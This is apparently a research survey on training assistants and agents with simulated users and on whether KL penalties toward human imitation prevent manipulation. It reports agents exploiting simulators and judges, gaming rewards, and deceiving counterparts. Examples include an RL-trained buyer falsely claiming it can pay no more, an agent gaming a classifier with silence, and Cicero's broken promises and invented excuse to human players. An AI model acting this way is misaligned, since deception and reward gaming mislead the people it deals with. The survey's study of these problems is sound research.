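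A team's score in Overcooked depends on how many soups it delivers, but many conversations have no comparable score, so developers often use another language model to judge them. The assistant can then exploit flaws in both the simulator and the judge. Tasks with a result that a program can check, such as whether a database contains the right booking, don't need a judge but still need a simulator.

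### Role-players, personas and models of real users

The simplest simulator is a role-player, a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a user with a certain goal. It requires no human data. But developers have usually trained such models to be helpful, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *ODYSSIM* that this training makes them too agreeable and too uniform to stand in for people.

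Role-players can also misrepresent how hard a task is. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent's performance with real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to carry out a user's request. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, 82% to 84% with three leading commercial models playing the user, and only 48% to 49% with two small open models. Simulators trained to behave like people came closer, with success rates within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

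Developers can widen a role-player's range of behaviour by giving it different personas in its instructions, such as an impatient user who expects short answers. But they have to think of the personas themselves, and the same helpful model plays them all. Phan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models exaggerate the traits they are told to show.

Another approach is to fine-tune a language model to predict what real users wrote next, which produces an imitation policy for the human side of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues built a large one from 21.4 million interactions in 62 public datasets. Many of the recordings didn't indicate who was speaking or why, so a language model wrote a description of the person and their goal from the first 60% of each conversation. Training a small version without such descriptions raised its perplexity on new human messages by 13%.

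Like other imitation policies, fine-tuned simulators learn only how people act in the situations their data covers. Conversations from 2023 show how people reacted to the chatbot they were using. An assistant trained with the simulator may learn to do things that chatbot never did, and the data won't include people's reactions to them.

### An experiment that changed only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters to people. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulators, keeping the training algorithm, judges and scoring instructions the same. The simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simply role-played a user, while another was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations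 with OpenAI's chatbots. Conversations lasted up to five rounds, and two language models that could see the user's goal judged each one on a scale from 0 to 10.

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. In each of at least five rounds, each person saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.

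The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% ± 4.2 of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people showed no clear preference between the two. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% ± 3.8 against the untrained assistant and 57.3% ± 3.8 against the one trained with the role-player. People often described its replies as more personal and more attentive to the conversation, though some found them too long.

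This is direct evidence that a more realistic simulator can produce an assistant that people like better, but the advantage is moderate and was shown only on writing tasks. The win rates are also weak evidence of how each assistant handles a whole conversation alone, because each often had to continue from a reply the other had written. They measure which reply people preferred at the time, and that reply may not have come from the assistant that served them better.

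### Personas and larger simulators

People judged only three of the assistants. For the others, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Three language models not used in the training judged by majority vote whether an answer satisfied each item.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant | Checklist items satisfied |
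|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The version with personas closed about half the gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of cases. The test may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because WildBench's requests also come from WildChat users. However, the researchers excluded those requests from the simulator's training data.

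The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist items. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding. We would expect this pattern if the assistant had learned to deal with users rather than to solve harder problems.

Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the persona version with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Neither produced a significantly better assistant than the original had, although the assistant trained with the larger model had a slight edge over the one trained with the smaller (53.3% ± 2.7). With fine-tuned simulators, going from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no clear difference, but the assistant trained with the 32-billion version won 56.8% of comparisons with the one trained with the 14-billion version.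 Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model playing a persona writes more fluently but not more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model learns more of the variety in its data.

### Swapping the simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations and used only for testing. The table shows the judges' average scores out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a column, because some simulators tend to produce higher scores than others.

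| Assistant trained with | Tested with role-player | Tested with personas | Tested with fine-tuned simulator | Tested with second fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-player | 88.5 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 83.8 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

When tested with the role-player, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did as well as the one trained with the role-player. The role-player-trained assistant did worse than the other when both were tested with the fine-tuned simulator. Training with the role-player raised the score by 20 points with the role-player but by only 12 with either fine-tuned simulator. In a related comparison, an assistant trained with a role-player that used real opening messages fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned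 simulator went on.

The assistant's gain with an unfamiliar simulator was still large, at 12 points, but people saw no improvement. One likely reason is that the swap changed the simulator but kept the judges that had supplied the training reward. An assistant that had learned to score well with those judges would do so with any simulator. The swap correctly identified the assistant that people preferred, but it would have been a poor measure of how much they benefited.

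### Simulator hacking

An agent can exploit its simulator even when no judge scores the conversation. *LOGIGEN* trains customer-service agents with a reward that depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state. The agent needs information from the customer to make the right changes, so it may learn to phrase questions in ways that lead the particular model simulating the customer to volunteer hints or agree too readily. The paper calls this user-simulator hacking.

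The researchers trained the same agent with two versions of one simulator that differed only in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model that gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1 picks the first one 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The low-temperature simulator therefore tends to give the same answer whenever the agent uses the same phrase.

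The agent trained at temperature 0.1 learned faster and earned more reward than the agent trained at temperature 1. But when GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, played the customer instead of the model used in training, the first agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The second agent's score with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or rose, and eventually passed the first agent's.

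Training reward was therefore misleading about which agent would do better with a new customer. The experiment doesn't measure how the agents do with people, since GPT-4.1 is itself a simulator. The scores could also mean that the agent got used to how one model writes, rather than that it exploited the simulator. Either way, the agent had learned something that didn't carry over, and making the wording more random reduced the problem.

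### Users who leave things out

Random wording accounts for only a small part of the differences between people. Real users also forget details, answer half a question or assume something is obvious. In Overcooked, practising with unskilled partners made agents work much better with a human proxy, so practising with less informative simulated users might help an assistant.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, found that it didn't. They made "weak" users by giving each sentence in a simulated customer's replies a fixed probability of being replaced with a note that it was inaudible. The customer's goals and knowledge stayed the same, and the simulator's input didn't show what the agent had missed. The table shows the success rates of a 4-billion-parameter agent on retail customer service tasks from τ²-bench and travel and restaurant booking tasks from ToolWOZ.

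| Trained with | Retail, full replies | Retail, 40% missing | Bookings, full replies | Bookings, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% missing | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% missing | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

When 40% of sentences were missing, the agents trained with weak users did no better than the agent trained only with full replies, except for a 2.5-point lead in one case. Three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, so that lead could easily be chance. In retail, training with weak users also made the agent worse with customers whose replies were complete. Neither mixing strong and weak users nor gradually making users weaker reliably improved results.

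Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask about five times as often after a missing sentence, but its success rate hardly changed. Bao and colleagues then restarted conversations from points where information had been lost. A single request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was missing, so the agent's problem was recognizing which missing detail mattered.

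GRPO is poorly suited to teaching this because it gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. Bao and colleagues' alternative, STAGPO, has the agent keep a hidden note of what the task requires, what is still missing and what it has already tried. When notes from several conversations match, the algorithm compares what the agent did next. Suppose the travel date is missing in three conversations with matching notes. In one, the agent asks for the date and succeeds two turns later. In the others, it repeats a failed search and never succeeds. A success is worth 1 and loses 5% of its value for each turn it takes, so the three choices are worth 0.90, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.30. The question is 0.60 above the average and gains credit in proportion to that difference, while each repeated search is 0.30 below it and loses credit in proportion.

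With this method, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained with weak users completed 76.8% of bookings when 40% of sentences were missing, compared with 72.0% for one trained with GRPO. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs that the researchers saw elsewhere, so it is only weak evidence for the method.

These results don't contradict *LOGIGEN*. A higher temperature varied what the customer wrote but left the necessary information in place, while masking removed information the agent needed to earn its reward. Masking also doesn't closely resemble vagueness, because a customer who forgot to mention a date will usually give it when asked, whereas a masked customer's answer may be masked too.

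### A simulator trained on reasons and difficult behaviour

Phan and colleagues tried to teach a simulator the awkward behaviour itself. They trained MIMESIS in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict users' messages in 21.2 million examples, drawn from Zhou and colleagues' collection.
2. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and how they felt about the replies. It practised writing such a private thought before each message.
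3. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for realistic behaviour, including 13 patterns that a language model had identified in those conversations. Examples are adding requirements late, refusing to answer a clarifying question and judging a reply by a standard the user never stated.

The reward for these patterns was

(2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5,

where the four scores measure whether the behaviour occurred (*e*), whether it came at a suitable time (*p*), how natural it was (*n*) and whether it fitted the facts of the task (*c*). A simulator that merely described the behaviour instead of acting it out lost half the reward. The scores came from a language model, so the simulator can learn to exploit a judge just as an assistant can. Zhou and colleagues saw such exploitation when they trained their own simulator and built detectors to reduce it.

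MIMESIS scored 94.0 for fidelity on a test that compares simulated with recorded conversations. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the other models, scored 80.6. To test whether agents also learn more from MIMESIS, Phan and colleagues trained one agent with it as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both in eight environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and averaged 29.5, while the other averaged 26.1.

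They raised the average further, to 31.1, by using the simulator's private thoughts. After each practice conversation, a coaching model read those thoughts and wrote a short note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then put more weight on the words the agent would have been more likely to write if it had seen the note. The finished agent doesn't see the thoughts or the notes.

The consistent lead makes it unlikely that the agent had learned only MIMESIS's peculiarities. One of the nine test simulators had learned from the same collection of conversations as MIMESIS, but the lead was just as clear with several commercial models. However, all nine were language models. An assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' plain role-player also did much better with unfamiliar simulators, but people did not prefer it. The MIMESIS results are therefore a good reason to test its agents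 with people, but not a substitute for doing so.

### Learning to bargain with a simulated seller

In most of these studies the simulated user wants the assistant to succeed. In a negotiation, the two sides want different prices, and the reward can favour one of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy products from a seller played by a fixed copy of the same model. The buyer has a secret budget *B*, and the seller has a secret cost *C*. If they agree on a price *P*, the buyer's reward is

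*R* = (*B* − *P*) / |*B* − *C*|.

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 gives a reward of 0.75, while a price of $50 or no deal gives 0. Offering more than the budget gives −1. If the cost is above the budget, every possible deal has a negative reward, so the agent should walk away. A program can calculate these rewards without a judge.

The researchers also guarded against one partner-specific exploit. The program intercepted any offer below the seller's own cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake. The guard doesn't stop the buyer from exploiting a seller that stays above its cost but gives in too easily.

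At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to make offers so low that many sellers walked away, then raised them enough to get deals again. Later in training, it lowered its opening offers again but still reached a deal in about 90% of the negotiations where one was possible. Liu and colleagues credit this to better persuasion. But the conversations also became longer, so the seller may have given way because the buyer kept asking, as Lewis and colleagues' simulated partner often did.

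The table compares average rewards on 128 new products. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, was the strongest buyer not trained for the task. It also acted as a seller that the trained buyer had not faced before.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Same buyer before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used in training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
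| Training model, begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Training model, insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 |
| Training model, refusing nearly everything | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer's reward fell by almost half when GPT-5.4 became the seller, but so did the reward of the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer. GPT-5.4 was probably a tougher seller, and most of what the agent had learned still worked. A downside of the training was that the trained buyer reached a deal with GPT-5.4 in 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer.

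Much of the reward came from the seller's share. When the untrained buyer reached a deal with the training model, the seller kept about 76% of the range between its cost and the buyer's budget, compared with about 16% when the buyer was trained. The reward had no term for the seller, so this shift counted entirely as improvement.

In the published example, the buyer had a budget of $56 and opened at $10. It later wrote "$30? I can go no higher. That's my best offer", and the seller accepted. The statement was false, since the buyer could have paid $26 more. Many people bluff this way when they bargain, and there is no obvious reason a human seller would be harder to fool. But every seller in these tests was a language model, so the tests can't show how often people would believe the bluff or walk away.

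### Competition that the training left out

Liu and colleagues' seller had only one buyer, but a person who dislikes an offer can often deal with somebody else. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent trained without rivals has to compete. In its simulated freight market, every carrier negotiates prices with every shipper (a company with goods to transport) at once. A matching procedure then pairs them, with shippers preferring the cheapest carrier they have a deal with.

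Nine kinds of program played each side. Two were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to set prices. The first had trained in isolated negotiations with one opponent at a time and earned a reward for closing a deal at a good price. The second had trained against one or two rivals and earned a positive reward only when it won the match. The table shows how they did as carriers.

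| Market | Matched, trained alone | Average profit, trained alone | Matched, trained with rivals | Average profit, trained with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 62% | $90 | 92% | $29 |
| Few carriers | 84% | $142 | 93% | $36 |
| Few shippers | 16% | $41 | 92% | $36 |

The agent trained alone earned more than all eight of its rivals when carriers were scarce, but it usually failed to get a match when shippers were scarce. In that second market, it earned about $255 per match, compared with about $40 for the agent trained with rivals, which suggests that it held out for prices that other carriers undercut. A test in a balanced market would have put it in the leading group and given little warning of these failures.

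Training with rivals prevented the collapse in matches but didn't produce a good negotiator. Even when shippers were scarce, the second agent earned no more on average than the first, and the best carrier earned $75. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the second agent's training. One input was supposed to describe how its other negotiations were going, but it never changed during practice, so the agent couldn't learn to use it.

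In a smaller version of the market, the researchers also tested nine language models that had instructions but no training in negotiation. These models did significantly worse than the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. The tournament included no humans and no language models trained to bargain, so it doesn't show how Liu and colleagues' buyer would do if sellers could choose among several buyers.

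## Whether staying close to human behaviour prevents manipulation

Liu and colleagues' buyer learned to tell sellers that it had reached its limit when it could have paid much more. A developer might try to prevent this by penalizing the buyer for departing from human behaviour, since people tell the truth in most of their messages. The argument has four premises:

1. People seldom manipulate each other, so an anchor policy fitted to their behaviour gives manipulative acts a low probability.
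2. The penalty makes an act more expensive the less probable it is under the anchor.
3. For manipulative acts, this price is higher than the reward they bring.
4. The anchor is accurate enough, and training follows the penalty closely enough, for the agent to face this price in practice.

The formula for a KL penalty guarantees that it penalizes rarer acts more heavily. Whether the other premises hold depends on how often people manipulate, how strong the penalty is and how good the anchor is.

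### The price of a rare act

Suppose an agent can either tell the truth or lie, and the anchor lies with probability *p*. If lying earns Δ more reward, the best policy under the piKL penalty has odds of lying equal to

[*p*/(1 − *p*)] exp(Δ/λ).

The agent lies half the time when these odds reach 1, which happens at

Δ = λ log[(1 − *p*)/*p*],

or about λ log(1/*p*) when *p* is small. For a lie that people tell 2% of the time, the advantage has to reach 3.9λ. For a trick to which the anchor gives a probability of one in a billion, such as a nonsense phrase that happens to confuse the partner, it has to reach 20.7λ.

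The penalty therefore discourages inhuman tricks far more strongly than human ones. If an agent could gain 10λ by lying, it would lie 99.8% of the time. If it could gain the same amount from the nonsense phrase, it would use it about once in 45,000 decisions. But the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an act's rarity, so the phrase is penalized only about five times as much as the lie, even though it is 20 million times rarer.

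Whether either price matters depends on λ. The table gives both as a share of a full win in Diplomacy.

| Penalty weight | Lie people tell 2% of the time | One-in-a-billion trick |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.07 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.21 |
| λ = 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| λ = 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

For comparison, suppose six players hold five supply centres each and the seventh holds four. If one of the six takes a centre from another, that player's share of the points rises from 15% to 21%, a gain of 0.06. At λ = 0.1, this gain is far too small to justify the lie or the trick. At λ = 0.003, it is easily enough to justify the lie and just enough to justify the trick.

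After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty for an action that the imitation policy gives a one-in-a-billion chance is only 0.002 of a full win. Diplodocus can't send messages, but the same penalty applies to a treacherous move. Its choices are limited mainly because, as Bakhtin and colleagues describe, it can choose only from a list of up to 30 likely actions per player. The list comes from the network trained in self-play, not from the imitation policy. Human behaviour still influences that network, because some of the planning it learned from used much higher values of λ.

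If a lie and an honest message earn the same reward, the formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the anchor, so the agent chooses between them as people do. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show that actual training can depart from this. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems, using a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, about 12.8% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all the problems had the same one, the share averaged 16.0% after training, with large differences between runs. At a higher learning rate, it ended about 60 percentage points above the starting level.

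The difference arises because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding an answer to one problem makes that answer more likely on the others too, and rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them. A false deadline that works on nearly every simulated customer resembles the shared wrong answer, so training could make it more common than the formula predicts. But Li and colleagues' training only maximized reward, and a strong KL penalty might have limited the rise of the wrong answer.

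### How often people lie

Diplomacy players have labelled their own lies, which gives a rough value for *p*. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 games in which players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. They classed 286 of these lies (1.7% of all messages) as deception about moves. The corresponding penalties are about 3.0λ for any lie and 4.1λ for a lie about moves.

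These averages understate the problem because people lie when it helps them. A good imitation policy takes the situation into account, so it gives lies a higher probability where they are useful. If half the players who are about to attack an ally send a reassuring message first, the penalty is the same whether or not the agent sends one. If most do, the penalty pushes the agent towards the lie.

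*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that keeping a language model close to a reference policy limits how much the probability of cheating can change, so cheating stays rare only if it was already rare in the reference. With a divergence of at most 0.1, for example, an agent could raise the frequency of a lie from 2% to about 11%, or that of a trick from one in a billion to about 0.7%. Even a small divergence therefore leaves room for occasional inhuman behaviour.

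### When the anchor is only a model of people

The penalty compares an agent with a model of people, not with people themselves. Suppose people never make a certain threat, but the imitation policy gives it a probability of 0.5% because the recordings can't rule it out. An agent that copies the imitation policy exactly pays no penalty and makes the threat once in 200 decisions, although its divergence from real people is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that even if people and the agent are both close to the imitation policy, the agent may not be close to people.

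Their main theorem concerns an idealized anchor called a Bayesian imitator. It begins with every computer program that could describe a person's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and shifts weight to those that best predict the recordings. The argument goes as follows:

1. Something happens that has never happened before, in the recordings or since.
2. For every program that fits the recordings, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until such an event and then pursues the agent's reward. The recordings can't count against the longer program, because both have made the same predictions so far.
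3. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about a millionth, of the shorter one's weight.
4. An agent that follows the longer programs therefore diverges from the imitator by at most 20 × log 2, or 13.9, in total, however many actions it goes on to take.

A policy that earns close to the maximum reward can stay within a fixed limit on divergence, even if the people in the recordings would never act that way. Adding more recordings reduces this problem only very slowly, because simple events that nobody has seen before keep occurring.

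The theorem requires the reward and the new event to be simple to describe, and it relies on an ideal imitator that nobody can compute. It proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Still, a real anchor that takes the whole conversation as input can behave similarly. After an agent tells one lie, the anchor may give later lies a higher probability because the earlier text suggests a dishonest speaker. Most of the penalty for departing from the anchor then falls on the first lie.

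Cohen and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's side and also served as the anchor. The agent earned reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. It had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for the conversation. They used a budget because they couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked. The agent either learned nothing or ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy.

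The agent learned to say nothing, the student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a middling score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the anchor assigned a high probability to further silence. With a budget of 10, the agent could favour behaviour that the anchor produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model to the agent with the larger budget 88.7% of the time.

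The experiment didn't show manipulation of a person, since the agent's behaviour was silence and the student was a language model. It also didn't confirm that reward-maximizing behaviour is usually simple. It did show an agent using a modest budget for departing from its anchor to switch to behaviour the anchor rarely produces, then continuing that behaviour with little further departure.

### When the reward contains extreme errors

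In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask what a KL penalty can do when the reward is wrong. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is what the designer wants and *X* is an error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *t* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*, and light-tailed otherwise.

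If an agent raises its chance of earning more than 1,000 points to one in 1,000, its average reward rises by about 1 point. If the anchor earned that much one time in a million, the change adds only about 0.006 to the divergence. If the anchor's chance was *e*<sup>−1000</sup>, it adds about 1. The agent can get the same gain with an arbitrarily small divergence by aiming for ever larger and rarer rewards, but only if the anchor's reward distribution has a heavy tail rather than a light one.

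Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the anchor, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the anchor. When the extreme values come from the error and *V* is light-tailed, those policies are worth no more to the designer than the anchor. They also prove that if *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, lowering λ can make the best policy's true value arbitrarily high.

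They tested two reward models for language models, and both appeared to have light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models rated unusually highly. Using the best example in 1% of answers would have increased the divergence by more than 13 and the average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed worse errors.

A reward with a fixed maximum also prevents this failure, so it can't occur in Diplomacy, where no score exceeds 1. But the encouraging theorem offers little reassurance about manipulation, because it assumes that the error in the reward is independent of the harm. If the designer cares about both sides of a negotiation but rewards only one, the error includes whatever the agent gains at the other person's expense, so it is not independent of the harm. Kwa and colleagues expect real reward errors to violate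 the independence assumption.

### Cleaner data and other penalties

One reply is to remove lies from the anchor's training data. If this worked perfectly, the anchor would never lie and lying would carry an infinite penalty. Partial filtering helps much less, again because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how often the anchor lies. Removing 90% of the lies, which cuts their frequency from 2% to 0.2%, raises the penalty from 3.9λ to 6.2λ. Removing 99% raises it to 8.5λ.

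Filtering also requires a way to recognize lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a detector that combines a message's wording with estimates of three things: what the recipient would gain if the offer were sincere, what they would lose if the sender betrayed them, and what the sender would gain. About 95% of the human messages it flagged were lies. When a language model simply judged the messages, it flagged nearly half of them. High precision keeps a filter from discarding honest messages, but the filter also has to catch nearly all the lies to change the penalty for lying by much.

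Cohen and colleagues propose using a "pessimistic" imitator instead, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If the set includes the correct model, an agent that stays within a KL limit of this imitator also stays within the same limit of the demonstrator, so it can never do anything the demonstrator would never do. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The agent could also still tell ordinary lies, because the people being imitated tell them.

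Another possibility is to measure distance differently. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare acts more severely. For an agent that always takes an action with anchor probability *p*, the two divergences are

KL = log(1/*p*) and χ² = 1/*p* − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the square root of χ² as their penalty. It is 7 for the 2% lie, compared with 3.9 for KL, and about 31,600 for the one-in-a-billion trick, compared with 20.7. It therefore penalizes inhuman tricks far more than KL does, but human lies only somewhat more.

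Laidlaw and colleagues also compare policies by the situations they reach, not just the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent gave slightly less insulin than the anchor at each step, which looked harmless but pushed glucose far outside the healthy range. On a health score where higher is better, the anchor scored −72.6, an agent with a KL penalty on its actions scored −73.4, and an agent with a chi-squared penalty on both the situations it reached and the actions it took scored −47.6. A similar penalty might discourage an agent from sending messages that are individually ordinary but lead people into unusual situations. The researchers did not test manipulation of people, and their guarantee assumes that the reward tracks the designer's aims under the anchor's behaviour.

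Not every alternative is stricter than KL. Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation, which measures how much probability an agent moves from one action to another, does worse. Under that limit, moving five percentage points of probability to a one-in-a-billion trick counts the same as moving them to a common action.

Developers can weaken a KL penalty without noticing if they keep resetting the anchor to the agent's latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training in *k* stages, with a reset after each, has the same best policy as training once with a penalty *k* times weaker. After five stages, the penalty for the 2% lie would be less than 0.8λ. But resets improved the true reward in the paper's experiments, so the weaker penalty doesn't always lead to worse behaviour.

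Developers can't simply raise λ either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty keeps an agent from outperforming its reference policy, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

### How Cicero plans and writes messages

The argument can be tested on the messages that Cicero, Meta's agent for Diplomacy with conversation, sent to real people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes entering Cicero in an online league where the other players were not told which games included an AI agent. Over 40 games, it averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents.

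On each turn, Cicero works as follows:

1. An imitation policy reads the board and Cicero's conversations and predicts what each player will do.
2. DiL-piKL uses these predictions as anchors to estimate the other players' policies. If keeping a promise would hurt the player who made it, the estimate allows for betrayal.
3. Cicero plans the action with the highest value of *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is the expected score, τ is the imitation policy and λ is 0.003.
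4. A language model writes messages to fit this action and an action that Cicero wants the recipient to take. Cicero chooses the latter from actions the recipient seems likely to accept, picking the one that is best for Cicero.
5. Filters discard messages that make no sense, conflict with the planned actions or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

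To teach Cicero's language model to match messages to plans, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with the moves they described. They took the labels from a second model, trained only on exchanges that seemed truthful. This model would label a false promise of support with the support promised, so the language model learned to write such messages when Cicero planned to give support. If the researchers had used the moves players actually made as labels, promises of support followed by attacks would have taught the language model to lie.

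Cicero's messages are tied to its plan at the time of writing, but they can still mislead people in several ways. Cicero may promise a move that it plans to make, then change its plan after the next message arrives. Its messages can also mention later turns, for which it uses moves predicted by an imitation model instead of its own plan. The last filter discards messages that would reveal a planned attack to its victim. Cicero may then send a friendlier message or none at all, which can leave the victim with a false belief even if Cicero has said nothing false about its moves.

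### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Meta's researchers wrote that they had controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", but acknowledged that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. According to Park and colleagues, Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park and colleagues found examples in the game records that conflict with this stronger claim. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, Cicero agreed to a demilitarized zone with England but soon proposed that Germany join it in attacking England. Cicero won that game with more than twice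 as many territories as the runner-up.

In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia's player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it first.

Park and colleagues conclude that Cicero planned deception in advance. The order of the North Sea messages supports this, because Cicero agreed on the invasion before it reassured England. But the messages alone don't establish what Cicero's planning module intended when it wrote to England. A promise to help if somebody invades concerns a future situation, and the language model could have produced it by imitating how people reassure their neighbours. The result for England was the same either way, and Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't depend on intent. However, a few chosen examples can't show how often Cicero misled people, so they don't refute the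 claim that it was "largely" honest.

One of Cicero's lies had little to do with strategy. After a technical fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Staying close to human behaviour probably made this lie more likely, because people who leave a game do give such excuses, and a truthful answer about a server fault would have sounded far less human.

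### Twenty-four games with Cicero

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero and people broke their word. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that AI agents were playing. Before each round of negotiation, they entered their planned moves, and they marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie.

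A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders. It also counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it.

| Measure | Cicero to people | People to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |
| Messages that recipients suspected of being lies | 14.4% | 7.1% |

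Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet people suspected its messages twice as often as each other's. Their suspicions were unreliable, as recipients spotted only five of the 45 deliberate lies that people told each other. People lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to other people.

The figures for broken commitments are uncertain. Only about half of the messages the detector flagged broke a commitment (precision 0.51), and it missed 29% of all messages that broke one. The comparison between Cicero and people would still hold if these errors affected both equally. But Cicero's messages dealt more with specific moves, which may have made them easier or harder to classify.

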